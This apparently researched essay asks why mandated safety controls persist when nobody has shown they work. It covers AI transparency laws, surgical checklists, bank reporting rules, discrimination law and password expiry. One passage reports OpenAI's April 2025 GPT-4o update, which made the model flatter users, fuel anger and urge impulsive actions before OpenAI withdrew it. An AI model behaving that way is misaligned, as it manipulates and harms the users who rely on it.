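# When AI safety controls are kept because regulators require them rather than because they work

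## What a mandated control is and what it means for one to work

A mandated control is a safety measure that a firm must operate because a law, a rule or a supervisor requires it. Banks have run such controls for decades. Laws in Europe and several American states now require companies that build the largest AI models to publish documents about their models, assess risks and report serious incidents. Such requirements usually begin as a response to a real danger, but they can outlast their usefulness or stay in force for years without anyone measuring their effect. Regulatory lock-in occurs when a required control persists because of the requirement and the interests built around it, regardless of what the control does for safety.

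Suppose a provider must file a signed statement that it red-teamed its model, meaning that testers deliberately tried to make the model fail or cause harm. The testers do their work in March, and an executive signs the statement in April. Over the following year, the provider retrains the model several times and releases each version under the same name. The statement on file is still true, but it describes a model that customers no longer use.

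That provider is invented, but the pace of updating is realistic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year, each involving new training. An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, results from OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

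OpenAI reserved red-teaming for frontier models (the most capable ones) and risky new product surfaces, so an ordinary update could go out without it. If the company had filed a red-team statement when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, that statement would still have been accurate after the April 2025 update, but mostly irrelevant to the updated model. A new red-team exercise might also have missed the update's sycophancy, because the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

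### Compliance and efficacy

Compliance means doing what the rule says, whether or not harm falls as a result. An attestation is a signed statement that somebody carried out a test or procedure, so it is evidence of compliance. Efficacy is the proportion by which a control reduces the harm it targets. If H₀ is the harm that would occur without the control and H₁ is the harm with it, efficacy is (H₀ − H₁) / H₀. A control that cuts expected incidents from ten a year to eight has an efficacy of 20%.

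H₀ is the harder quantity to measure. Once every firm must operate the control, nobody can observe what happens without it, so researchers have to estimate H₀ from earlier years, from places that lack the rule or from an experiment. A compliance rate is the share of firms under the duty that carry it out. It avoids this difficulty because it includes neither quantity.

| | The control reduces harm | The control does not reduce harm |
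|---|---|---|
| Firms comply | Harm falls, as the drafters intended | Firms bear the cost and harm stays where it was |
| Firms do not comply | Preventable harm continues | Firms break the rule and nobody is less safe for it |

The compliance rate shows how firms divide between the rows but gives no information about the columns, because 98% compliance is equally possible in either. It does limit how much a control can prevent, since even a well-designed control prevents little if hardly anyone operates it.

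In surgery, researchers have measured outcomes as well as paperwork. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is a short list of steps for the operating team to confirm around an operation. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reports that in an early study, published by Haynes and colleagues in 2009, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Ontario then made checklists mandatory and required its hospitals to report the share of operations in which staff used one.

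Urbach, Govindarajan, Saskin and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after they adopted a checklist, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

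The compliance figures were also open to doubt, as The Hospitalist's headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* suggests. In an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, Lucian Leape argued that complications fall when staff perform the actions on the list, not when they merely tick the boxes. He wrote that if a hospital must complete a checklist, whoever is responsible for the documentation will make sure every box is ticked. Without direct observation, then, a compliance rate may put a hospital in the wrong row.

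### Four situations that look alike

A mandated control with no visible benefit may never have worked, because its drafters relied on a mechanism that did not exist. For instance, they may have required a warning that no one reads. Better enforcement will not help in that case, and the sensible course is to drop the control or design a different one.

Other controls worked once but have since become less effective. The early evidence for them is valid but out of date, like the March red-team results for a model that the provider has since retrained. Such a control may be worth repairing, and people who defend it by citing its record are right that it used to work.

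A control may also work without anyone having measured its effect. This is often true of controls that deter, because a criminal who hears about an identity check and never applies for an account leaves no trace in the firm's files. Abolishing such a control because no study exists would do harm.

A control may work only alongside others. An identity check may stop few people on its own, but it gives investigators a name to pursue when a monitoring system flags an account. An evaluator who tests either measure alone may find almost no effect, and a regulator who then removes one also weakens the other.

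People looking at the same numbers can disagree about which of these they are seeing. In Global News' *No gains from use of safe surgery checklist in Ont., study suggests*, the study's lead author thought that earlier claims for the checklist may have been overstated. Jason Leitch, clinical director of Scotland's National Health Service, replied that Ontario had not implemented it properly. Scotland had cut surgery-related deaths by 23% over six years with a set of measures that included checklists. That figure fits the idea that checklists need other measures alongside them, but supports it only weakly, because it does not separate the checklist's effect from that of the other measures or of other improvements in surgery over the same period. Observers in Ontario's operating theatres could have tested Leitch's explanation by checking how staff used the checklist, which mortality figures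 alone don't show.

### Why missing evidence is not evidence of no effect

There may be no evidence that a control works simply because nobody has studied it. A study can also be too imprecise to settle the question. In Ontario, the odds of death were 9% lower after hospitals adopted the checklist (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). Across the 106,370 procedures in the later period, that interval covers anything from roughly 150 deaths averted to roughly 20 extra deaths. Such an imprecise result does not show that the checklist did nothing, but it is evidence against a benefit as large as the near-halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues found, at least for the checklist as Ontario ran it. A null result can therefore be informative if the study was big enough to detect the claimed effect.

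The difficulty is worse for the gravest AI harms because they are rare. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose such an incident would happen once in twenty years on average, and a control halves that rate. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of a decade without one is e^(−0.25), about 78%, if the control works, and e^(−0.5), about 61%, if it does nothing. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be only about 1.3 times as likely with a working control as with a useless one. Counting disasters is a poor way to judge such a control, and a regulator who wants to know how well it works needs a more direct measure, such as how many deliberately planted bad cases it catches.

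None of this justifies assuming indefinitely that an unmeasured control works. The lack of a study is as consistent with a control that has never prevented anything as with one that works.

### How a control decays

A control that once reduced harm can stop doing so in several ways, and more than one may occur at once.

- Adversaries adapt: people whom the control used to stop learn what it looks for and change their behaviour, for example by borrowing someone else's identity.
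- The technology changes: the control still fits an older system, as when a test report describes a model that its developer has since retrained.
- A fixed threshold drifts: the number in the rule stays put while prices, computing costs or methods move, so that the rule catches far more than its drafters meant, or far less.
- The activity moves elsewhere: customers or developers shift to a provider, product or country that the rule does not cover.

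AI law already contains the kind of threshold that drifts. The RAISE Act applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. More developers will cross that threshold if computing gets cheaper, but a dangerous model may fall below it if training methods improve. It is hard to predict which effect will matter more.

Controls may decay fastest when the technology changes. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was released and withdrawn in under a week, whereas the RAISE Act requires large developers to review their safety frameworks once a year. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that lawmakers should begin with mandated transparency because detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology. His argument has some merit, since a duty to disclose does not tie developers to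 one technique. But disclosures also become outdated, and the Act requires a new transparency report only for a new or "substantially modified" model. Each large developer states in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

### Three AI controls and the laws behind them

Three controls make useful test cases for AI because each depends on a different chain of events to reduce harm. A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is, and often who owns or controls it, before a firm provides a service, which in AI means computing power or access to a model. The check helps if it turns dangerous customers away, deters them or makes them traceable. A model card describes a model's purpose, performance, limits and tests. It can reduce harm only if someone reads it and acts differently, or if writing it leads the developer to fix something. A red-team attestation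 reduces harm less directly, since the testers must find real faults, the developer must repair them, and the repaired model must be the one people use.

Three laws account for much of the new duty to document and test models:

- The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers AI systems according to risk and general-purpose models according to capability, is partly in force. By the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026, while the rules for high-risk systems wait until December 2027 and August 2028.
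- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, and is in force.
- New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and creates a state office to administer them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, but according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. It is not yet in force, although EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration for large developers has opened.

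Both state laws address efficacy. SB 53 requires large developers to cover the use of third parties to assess how effective their mitigations are, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and the RAISE Act has a nearly identical item. But the New York penalties depend on compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or safeguards, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own framework. A developer that faithfully operated a useless safeguard and described it honestly would commit none of these violations.

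Most of these duties are too recent for anyone to have seen them stop working but remain required. As of December 2026, SB 53 has applied for eleven months, European enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began four months ago, and New York's enforcement has not begun. The claim that AI controls persist without working is therefore partly a forecast based on older fields, especially bank reporting rules, which have existed for more than fifty years.

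The forecast could turn out wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk entrenching ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law's disclosures should generate evidence for later rules. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on someone using the disclosures to estimate whether the safeguards reduce harm. In New York, the new office must report on incidents and recommend any changes to the law every year, beginning in 2028.

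## Why firms and regulators keep a control that no longer works

A firm that thinks about dropping a safety control compares the money it would save with the trouble it would invite. When a law requires the control, the firm does better to keep it as long as

cost of the control < (chance of being caught without it × penalty) + (reduction in the firm's own losses).

This rule leaves out harm to anyone outside the firm. The control's efficacy matters only through the last term, and only to the extent that the control prevents harm to the firm itself.

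Suppose a control costs $2 million a year, and a firm that drops it has a 10% chance each year of being caught and paying a $50 million penalty. The expected penalty is $5 million a year, so the firm gains $3 million a year on average by keeping the control, even if the control prevents no losses. It would drop a useless control only if the chance of being caught fell below 4% or the penalty fell below $20 million. It would also keep a control that made things worse, as long as its own losses rose by less than $3 million a year.

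Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, cites a penalty of that size, a $50 million fine on AmSouth, an American bank that had failed to file suspicious activity reports (SARs). US financial institutions must file these reports on transactions that may involve crime.

A firm has the same financial reason not to replace an old control with a better one. Suppose its engineers devise a safer method that costs $1 million, but the rule requires the old one, which costs $2 million. Switching would save the firm $1 million but expose it to an expected penalty of $5 million. It could run both for $3 million, but adding the new method would pay off only if it reduced the firm's own losses by more than $1 million.

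### When higher fines make reports less useful

When a control depends on judgement, a penalty affects how well a firm operates it as well as whether the firm has it. The economist Takáts modelled this for bank reporting.

In the model, a bank handles a transaction that may or may not be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it a signal that is usually right. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows. The government then decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but it does not fine the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

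In an invented example, a bank handles 10,000 transactions, 100 of which are laundering, and its signal is right 90% of the time. Monitoring costs $10 per transaction and a report costs $100. If the bank reports only the transactions that look suspicious, it files 1,080 reports, 90 of them about real laundering. Investigators can concentrate on the reported transactions. Suppose their best plan gives them a 74% chance of uncovering the truth about a reported transaction and a 1% chance for an unreported one.

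If a transaction seems innocent, the chance that it is laundering is 10 in 8,920, and the chance that the government would find out is 1%, so the bank's chance of being fined for not reporting it is about 1 in 89,200. If the fine is below $8.92 million, a $100 report costs more than the expected fine. Above that figure, the bank saves money by reporting every transaction, and investigators receive 10,000 reports that don't help them decide where to look.

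| Fine for a missed case | Reports filed | Laundering among reports | Laundering cases prosecuted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 9 |
| About $231,000 to $8.92 million | 1,080 | 1 in 12 | 67 |
| Above $8.92 million | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 9 |

If there is no fine, the bank does not monitor, and investigators must search blindly. They search just as blindly when the fine is very high, but the bank has also spent money on monitoring and reports. Takáts calls this result "crying wolf". Supervisors and banks call it defensive filing when a bank reports to avoid a penalty rather than because the report is likely to be useful.

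Takáts recommends lower fines, a fee for each report, and a "safe harbour" that protects banks with good reporting records from fines for a time. The fee would make a bank take account of how each extra report dilutes the others, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more, which already raises the bank's risk of being caught. Lower reporting costs also encourage excessive reporting, because a bank that can file at almost no cost has little reason to hold back.

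The US figures Takáts gathered fit the model. Fines and reports both rose steeply in the years to 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But these are only national trends, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, especially after the September 2001 attacks changed their priorities.

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar uninspected banks. Inspections led banks to file about 18% more reports. Reports that Italy's financial intelligence unit rated as high-risk rose about as much as those it rated low-risk, and the high-risk share did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have simply added poor reports. The effect came mainly from inspections that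 led to formal action, such as a reprimand or a proposed fine.

All four authors worked for the Bank of Italy or its intelligence unit, which carry out the inspections, so they were assessing their own employers. They still reported that, after an inspection, banks rated a larger share of their own reports as high-risk, while the intelligence unit's ratings showed no similar shift. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have sincerely believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to look as if they had improved.

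A second Italian study points the other way. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) examined 2009 to 2012, after Italy stopped relying on fixed criteria and told banks to judge the risk for themselves. They concluded that false alarms probably increased. They also inferred from their model, rather than from a count, that banks missed fewer real cases.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns the effect of an extra inspection and the other concerns a change in the whole system. In Takáts's model, more pressure can also improve reports. In the example above, raising the fine from nothing to $1 million improves them greatly. Reports get worse only once the penalty is high enough that the bank stops being selective about what it reports, and that threshold cannot be determined from a statute.

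New York's RAISE Act has part of the same structure, since it penalises a large developer for failing to report a safety incident. Dilution should be a smaller danger there than in banking, because an office that receives reports from a few large developers can read them all. The danger would grow if lawmakers extended the duty to thousands of firms that use AI.

### The regulator's side

A regulator could repeal a control that does nothing, but the official who signs the repeal takes a personal risk. Suppose the incident that the control targets has a 5% chance of happening in any year, with or without the control. The chance of at least one incident over ten years is then about 40%. If the rule is still in force when an incident happens, the official can point out that firms were following it. If the official has repealed it, critics will link the incident to the repeal, and nobody will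 be able to prove to them that it would have happened anyway. Keeping the useless rule only costs a little money each year, and there is no particular day when it visibly fails.

The history of American anti-money-laundering (AML) law is consistent with this account. Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* describes it as "a largely one-way ratchet", because the rules' aims and scope have mostly grown. Banks had successfully resisted a general duty to investigate their customers until the attacks of September 2001, after which Congress imposed it with little opposition. But lawmakers may have expanded the rules because the threats were real, so this history doesn't show how much of the growth comes from fear of blame.

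Officials can also signal leniency without repealing a rule. According to Takáts, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, leaked an internal memorandum in 2005 to signal that it had no zero-tolerance policy. Such a signal may reduce defensive filing, but the rule remains in force, and the next head of the agency can enforce it strictly again.

Supervisors also tend to examine what they can verify. An examiner can open a customer's file and see whether it contains a copy of a passport, but it is much harder to find out whether the passport check has kept any criminals away. Takáts draws a similar contrast between two kinds of bank report. A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) on cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and an examiner can later confirm whether it did. A bank must also report suspicious transactions, but nobody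 can fully reconstruct whether a transaction should have seemed suspicious to a clerk at the time. A supervisor with limited staff will therefore learn much more about compliance than about whether the controls work. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) notes that the international AML system has achieved broad compliance in more than 180 countries, while critics question its "outcome effectiveness".

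The law adds to this inertia because a rule remains in force until somebody repeals it, unless lawmakers include a sunset clause, which makes it expire on a set date. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Judge and Kashyap point out that nobody has ever changed it, although inflation means that it now covers far more transactions.

Repealing a rule can also take as much work as adopting it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled that a federal agency had not properly justified its decision to rescind a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. An agency that wants to remove a safety rule must give reasons that will hold up in court, and it may have few if nobody has measured the rule's effect. This burden was useful in the airbag case, because airbags save lives, but it also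 protects rules that do nothing.

### Vendors, auditors and incumbents

Vendors and auditors also gain from a mandate. A company that sells identity checks has guaranteed customers for as long as the law requires the checks. Those customers need a product that satisfies an examiner, so vendors have less reason to compete on how much crime their products prevent. Auditors have a similar stake, because when the law requires firms to be audited, they have to hire an auditor.

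Large incumbents may benefit from keeping a control even though they pay for it. A control that costs every firm $2 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue from a company with sales of $1 billion and 20% from one with $10 million. The bigger company can afford the control, and may want the rule kept if it discourages smaller rivals from entering the market. Looney's (2012) master's thesis, *Diffusion of the Unproven*, argues that large financial firms have used anti-money-laundering requirements in this way.

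The evidence for that claim is weak. Looney concedes that nobody has a reliable measure of how well AML policies work, which makes it hard to tell a self-serving requirement from a useful one. For years, banks opposed the duty to investigate customers, which suggests they saw it mainly as a cost. In AI, a legal threshold may weaken the effect. A start-up that trains only small models falls outside the RAISE Act and pays nothing to comply, although a firm approaching the threshold would still have to consider the expense.

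### How courts come to accept the paperwork

Courts can give a firm more reason to keep an ineffective control. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described how this happened with American laws against workplace discrimination. She studied symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the structures and documents that a law seems to require without changing the practice the law was meant to change.

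The process begins with a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination by employers but did not prescribe an office or procedure to prevent it. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies, setting up grievance procedures and appointing equal-opportunity officers, partly to show that they took the law seriously. As these structures spread, personnel managers and lawyers came to equate them with compliance. Employers' lawyers then presented them in court as evidence of good faith, and judges, many of whom had worked for or represented large organisations, began to accept this evidence. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity because the organisations a law regulates end up shaping what the law means.

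*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. It defined deference as a judge inferring from the existence of a policy or procedure that an employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the policy or procedure worked. Deference increased over the period. It was most likely where the employee had little power and where the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives.

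Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, examined who won in court. By 1999, judges deferred to at least one employer structure, such as a policy, in more than 35% of district court opinions. Each structure that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with about two-thirds lower odds that the employee won anything. When a judge examined a structure and found it adequate, the odds were about 70% lower. Employers thus gained nearly as much from a policy the judge had not examined as from one the judge had examined and found adequate.

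In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's complaints procedure required her to complain first to that supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court knew about these flaws and still ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

Written opinions do not reveal how a judge reached a decision, so some judges may have decided for the employer first and mentioned the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. The pattern held after they accounted for judges' politics, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. They add that employers learn much the same lesson even if judges did decide first. A company that reads these rulings will conclude that a written policy offers legal protection, whether or not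 the policy changes anything.

When a court accepts a document as proof of diligence, the firm has another reason to keep producing it, because it reduces what the firm expects to pay in lawsuits as well as in fines. Judges deciding whether an AI developer took reasonable care could treat a model card or a red-team attestation the same way. The danger is greatest where the statute is vague and outsiders cannot easily observe the safety work.

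Internal structures can work. Krieger and colleagues cite research which found that plans holding the employer accountable for concrete goals increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and diversity evaluations did little.

### Compulsory password changes

Several of these forces also affected password rules, whose effects researchers could measure. For years, official guidelines called for organisations to make users change their passwords regularly, often every 90 days. This was meant to limit how long a stolen password would work and to leave attackers too little time to guess one by brute force.

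Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested the claim about stolen passwords in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010). They wrote software that tried to predict a user's next password from an earlier one, using old passwords from more than 7,700 university accounts. People often make small changes, such as raising a number at the end by one. For 17% of accounts, the software needed fewer than five guesses, few enough to try on an ordinary login page. An attacker who had also stolen the file of encrypted passwords could find the new password for 41% of accounts, in about three seconds each.

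Expiry still had some effect in these results, since the software failed to guess the new password for most accounts. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes widely used security guidelines, argued that users pick weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon. It also warned that expiry creates a false sense of security, because NIST expected attackers who know an old password to try the same common changes that users make.

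NIST withdrew its support for routine password changes in 2016, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) followed in 2020. NIST at first discouraged organisations from requiring periodic changes ("SHOULD NOT") but didn't prohibit it. The current version of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibits the practice ("SHALL NOT") for any organisation that claims to follow the guidelines. Organisations should still make users change a password when there is evidence that somebody has stolen it.

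Many companies kept the old rule. In *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023) surveyed German companies several times after the BSI changed its advice. The share using password expiry had fallen significantly since 2019, but in 2023, 45% of participants said their company still had it. The researchers recruited participants through the BSI's newsletter, so these companies were probably better informed than most.

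Regulatory lock-in explains only part of this persistence. Some participants mistakenly believed that regular password changes improved security, which better information could correct. Some said their company could not detect compromised accounts, in which case the BSI still allows regular changes as a fallback. Others kept the rule because a stakeholder required it, so new evidence about passwords makes no difference to them until that stakeholder also acts on it.

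One such requirement comes from the payment card industry's data security standard, which binds businesses that handle card payments. The standard kept requiring a password change every 90 days for years after NIST's reversal. Version 4.0, published in 2022, limited the rule to accounts protected only by a password, and it lets businesses continuously analyse the security of those accounts instead. A company can therefore satisfy both NIST and the card industry, but it first has to add another form of authentication or set up continuous analysis. A small shop may find it easier to keep changing passwords.

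News of the reversal also spread slowly. Eight years after the change, Hickford commented on NIST's draft in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration* (2024), asking for plainer wording because many security professionals he had worked with still believed that NIST recommended expiry. This is one person's experience.

Password expiry was in some respects an easy control to drop, because its critics had data, users disliked it, and NIST and the BSI could revise their guidelines without new legislation. An AI rule written into a statute would have none of these advantages unless somebody arranged for them.

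### Persistence as the purpose of a mandate

Defenders of mandates can reply that a mandate is meant to keep controls in place when firms would rather drop them. For example, a control might cost a firm $2 million a year and prevent $30 million a year of harm, all of it to people outside the firm. Without a mandate, the firm would drop the control, because it pays the whole cost and gets none of the benefit. With one, the control stays and society is $28 million a year better off. But the firm couldn't tell this control from a useless one by looking at its own accounts, because neither reduces the firm's losses.

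This reply is correct, so a company's report that it doesn't benefit from a control is only weak evidence that the control is useless. The fact that firms would abandon a rule if they could doesn't count against it either. Judge and Kashyap criticise the American anti-money-laundering system at length but still regard it as an obvious improvement on having no such rules.

The reply justifies keeping a control when a firm wants to save money, but not when good evidence shows that nobody benefits. A mandate takes the decision away from the firm, so the regulator becomes responsible for checking whether outsiders benefit, and it has the reasons described above for not checking. When a sound study finds no effect, the mandate is working as intended if officials revise the rule or can point to a measured benefit that the study missed. Lock-in is the better explanation if the rule stays and its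 supporters can cite only the requirement itself.

Deterrence complicates that test, since a bank that finds few launderers may have frightened them away. In a model by Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, a potential launderer compares the expected punishment for laundering with the expected punishment for staying honest, since banks sometimes report innocent customers. Only the difference between the two deters laundering. If a bank reports everybody, a launderer is no more likely to face trouble than an honest customer, and the difference disappears. Deterrence therefore can't justify keeping a control that no longer distinguishes the guilty from the innocent.

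If a control that does discriminate also deters offenders, harm should fall after the control begins, and fall most where offenders know about it and expect it to work. Total harm across all places and methods should also fall. Research by the economist Alessandro Peri and a co-author is about how rules against money laundering in one part of the world can cause laundering to take hold elsewhere and in other forms (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026). A regulator who looked only at the place with the strict rule would see a decline and might call it deterrence, although the money had moved elsewhere.

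A control that works only alongside others is harder to judge, but records of use can help. If identity checks support investigations, investigators should be able to name cases in which a verified identity led them to a suspect, and to say how often they could have found the same person another way. A trial can go further by comparing results with both identity checks and a monitoring system, with each alone, and with neither. If removing the identity checks makes no difference even while the monitoring system is running, the claim that the two need each other has failed for that pair. An evaluator would have to repeat the trial before saying the same about a different monitoring system.

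## What fifty years of bank reporting rules have achieved

American banks have filed currency transaction reports (CTRs) on large cash transactions for more than fifty years, yet nobody has found out whether the reports reduce crime. Officials can count the reports that banks file and roughly count those that investigators open, but they seldom record what happens after that.

### From the bank counter to the investigator

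Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $6,000 in cash at a bank in the morning, and an employee deposits another $5,000 for the restaurant at a different branch that afternoon. Neither deposit exceeds $10,000, but the bank must file a CTR because together they total $11,000. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that a bank must add up all the cash it knows people have deposited for the same customer during one business day.

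Software often flags the total. Staff then verify who brought the cash, collect the customer's details and fill in a form with 57 fields, whether or not they suspect the restaurant of anything. They send the form electronically to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system.

A bank has to use judgement to decide whether to file a SAR. It must file one if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Increase Law Enforcement Use of Bank Secrecy Act Reports* (2020) describes the usual steps. Software or an employee flags unusual activity, and an analyst investigates. If the bank decides that the activity is suspicious, it files a report describing it and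 keeps watching the customer. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report.

Both kinds of report go into the same FinCEN database, which authorised agencies can search through an online portal. Some federal agencies also copy the data into their own systems. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), users ran about 2.5 million searches through FinCEN's tool that year and more than 61 million through those agencies' own systems.

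An investigator who already has a suspect usually searches every type of report at once by name or date of birth. CTRs serve mostly as reference material for such searches, but SARs can also start a case. Teams of federal, state and local officers meet regularly to review the SARs from their district, and the FBI runs a monthly search and emails agents when a report matches one of their open cases.

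### The $10,000 report

The Bank Secrecy Act let the Treasury set the threshold for cash reports, and the Treasury chose $10,000 in a regulation it completed in 1972. If the threshold had kept pace with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 by 2023.

Institutions filed 12.9 million CTRs in fiscal year 2002, 20.9 million in 2023 and 21.5 million in 2025. Inflation probably accounts for some of the rise, but lawmakers also extended the duty to more kinds of business, and software got better at adding up separate deposits. The spread of card payments may have offset part of the increase. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year from 2014 to 2023. Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have cut them by 65% in 2023.

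GAO compared the roughly 167 million CTRs that institutions filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 with the access logs of FinCEN's portal. Law enforcement users had viewed or downloaded about 9 million of them, or 5.4%, most of them only once. Some of the reports were too new for many people to have needed them yet, but even among those from 2014, investigators had opened only 7.6% by the end of fiscal 2023.

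The portal's logs don't cover the agencies' own systems, so GAO obtained separate logs from five agencies. In fiscal 2023, users of the portal and those systems together opened about 4 million of the decade's reports, or less than 3%. This figure does not replace the 5.4% because it covers only one year of access. The ten-year share across all systems is probably higher than 5.4%, but GAO's most complete agency data covered only 2023.

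The logs can also overstate or understate how much investigators use the reports. A portal user can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, and the tax investigators' system records a CTR as accessed whenever somebody loads a page that includes information from it. But an investigator may read all they need on the portal's results screen without opening the report, which leaves no record. An investigator can also learn something from a search that finds no reports, for example that a bank has been failing to file them.

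GAO also surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies that could search the reports directly, and 197 of them (60%) replied between November 2023 and January 2024. GAO estimated that 96% of agencies had used CTRs since January 2021, that 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions, and that 76% thought a higher threshold would harm their work.

State and local agencies were more likely to reply than federal ones, so GAO weighted the answers by type of agency. This would not correct the results if agencies that liked the reports were more likely to reply. Banks also pay to produce the CTRs, so the agencies have little reason to give any up.

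A reference collection can be useful even if its access rate is low. Most people look up very few of the entries in a telephone directory, but the publisher can't know in advance which ones they will need. FinCEN could still look for types of report that investigators hardly ever need, and GAO found that they open some types less often than others. In fiscal 2023, investigators opened 9.8% of recent CTRs from money services businesses, such as money transmitters, but 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. They opened 1.5% of the decade's reports about petrol stations, compared with 2.3% of all reports.

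Investigators opened about 3.4% of reports on transactions of more than $50,000 and 2.2% of reports on smaller ones, a smaller difference than one might expect. Since smaller transactions are much more common, these rates imply that roughly four-fifths of the reports investigators opened that year were for less than $50,000. An inflation-adjusted threshold would therefore have removed at least 90% of filings, including most of those that investigators opened.

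GAO concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number of unused CTRs, for instance by raising the threshold or exempting more businesses, without making the system less useful. IRS Criminal Investigation, the branch of the American tax authority that investigates crimes, replied that a higher threshold would seriously damage its work. The access figures give some support to that claim, but the harm would depend on whether investigators could get the same information elsewhere. Many agencies told GAO that they could have used other sources instead of CTRs.

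| Alternative to CTRs | Agencies that could have used it with similar efficiency | Agencies that could have used it less efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| SARs about matters other than evading the $10,000 rule | 64% | 26% |
| Bank records | 51% | 40% |
| Tax records | 26% | 37% |

These estimates reflect what agencies believed they could have done. A trial in which some investigators worked without CTRs would provide better evidence.

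Officials also credit CTRs with a benefit that access logs cannot measure. Criminals know about the $10,000 rule and split their deposits to avoid it, which is itself a crime called structuring. A bank that suspects structuring must file a SAR, so the cash rule may expose people whose transactions never lead to a CTR. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year from 2019 to 2023. But bankers told GAO that some customers split deposits only because they dislike giving personal information, so this number overstates how many criminals the rule exposes.

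Banks could file fewer currency transaction reports under the existing rules by exempting certain business customers. Large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do so because an exemption takes more time, costs more and carries more legal risk than filing. At smaller banks, many customers don't qualify. Officials from IRS Criminal Investigation, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations, which use the reports, supported exempting more low-risk cash businesses, such as well-established restaurants.

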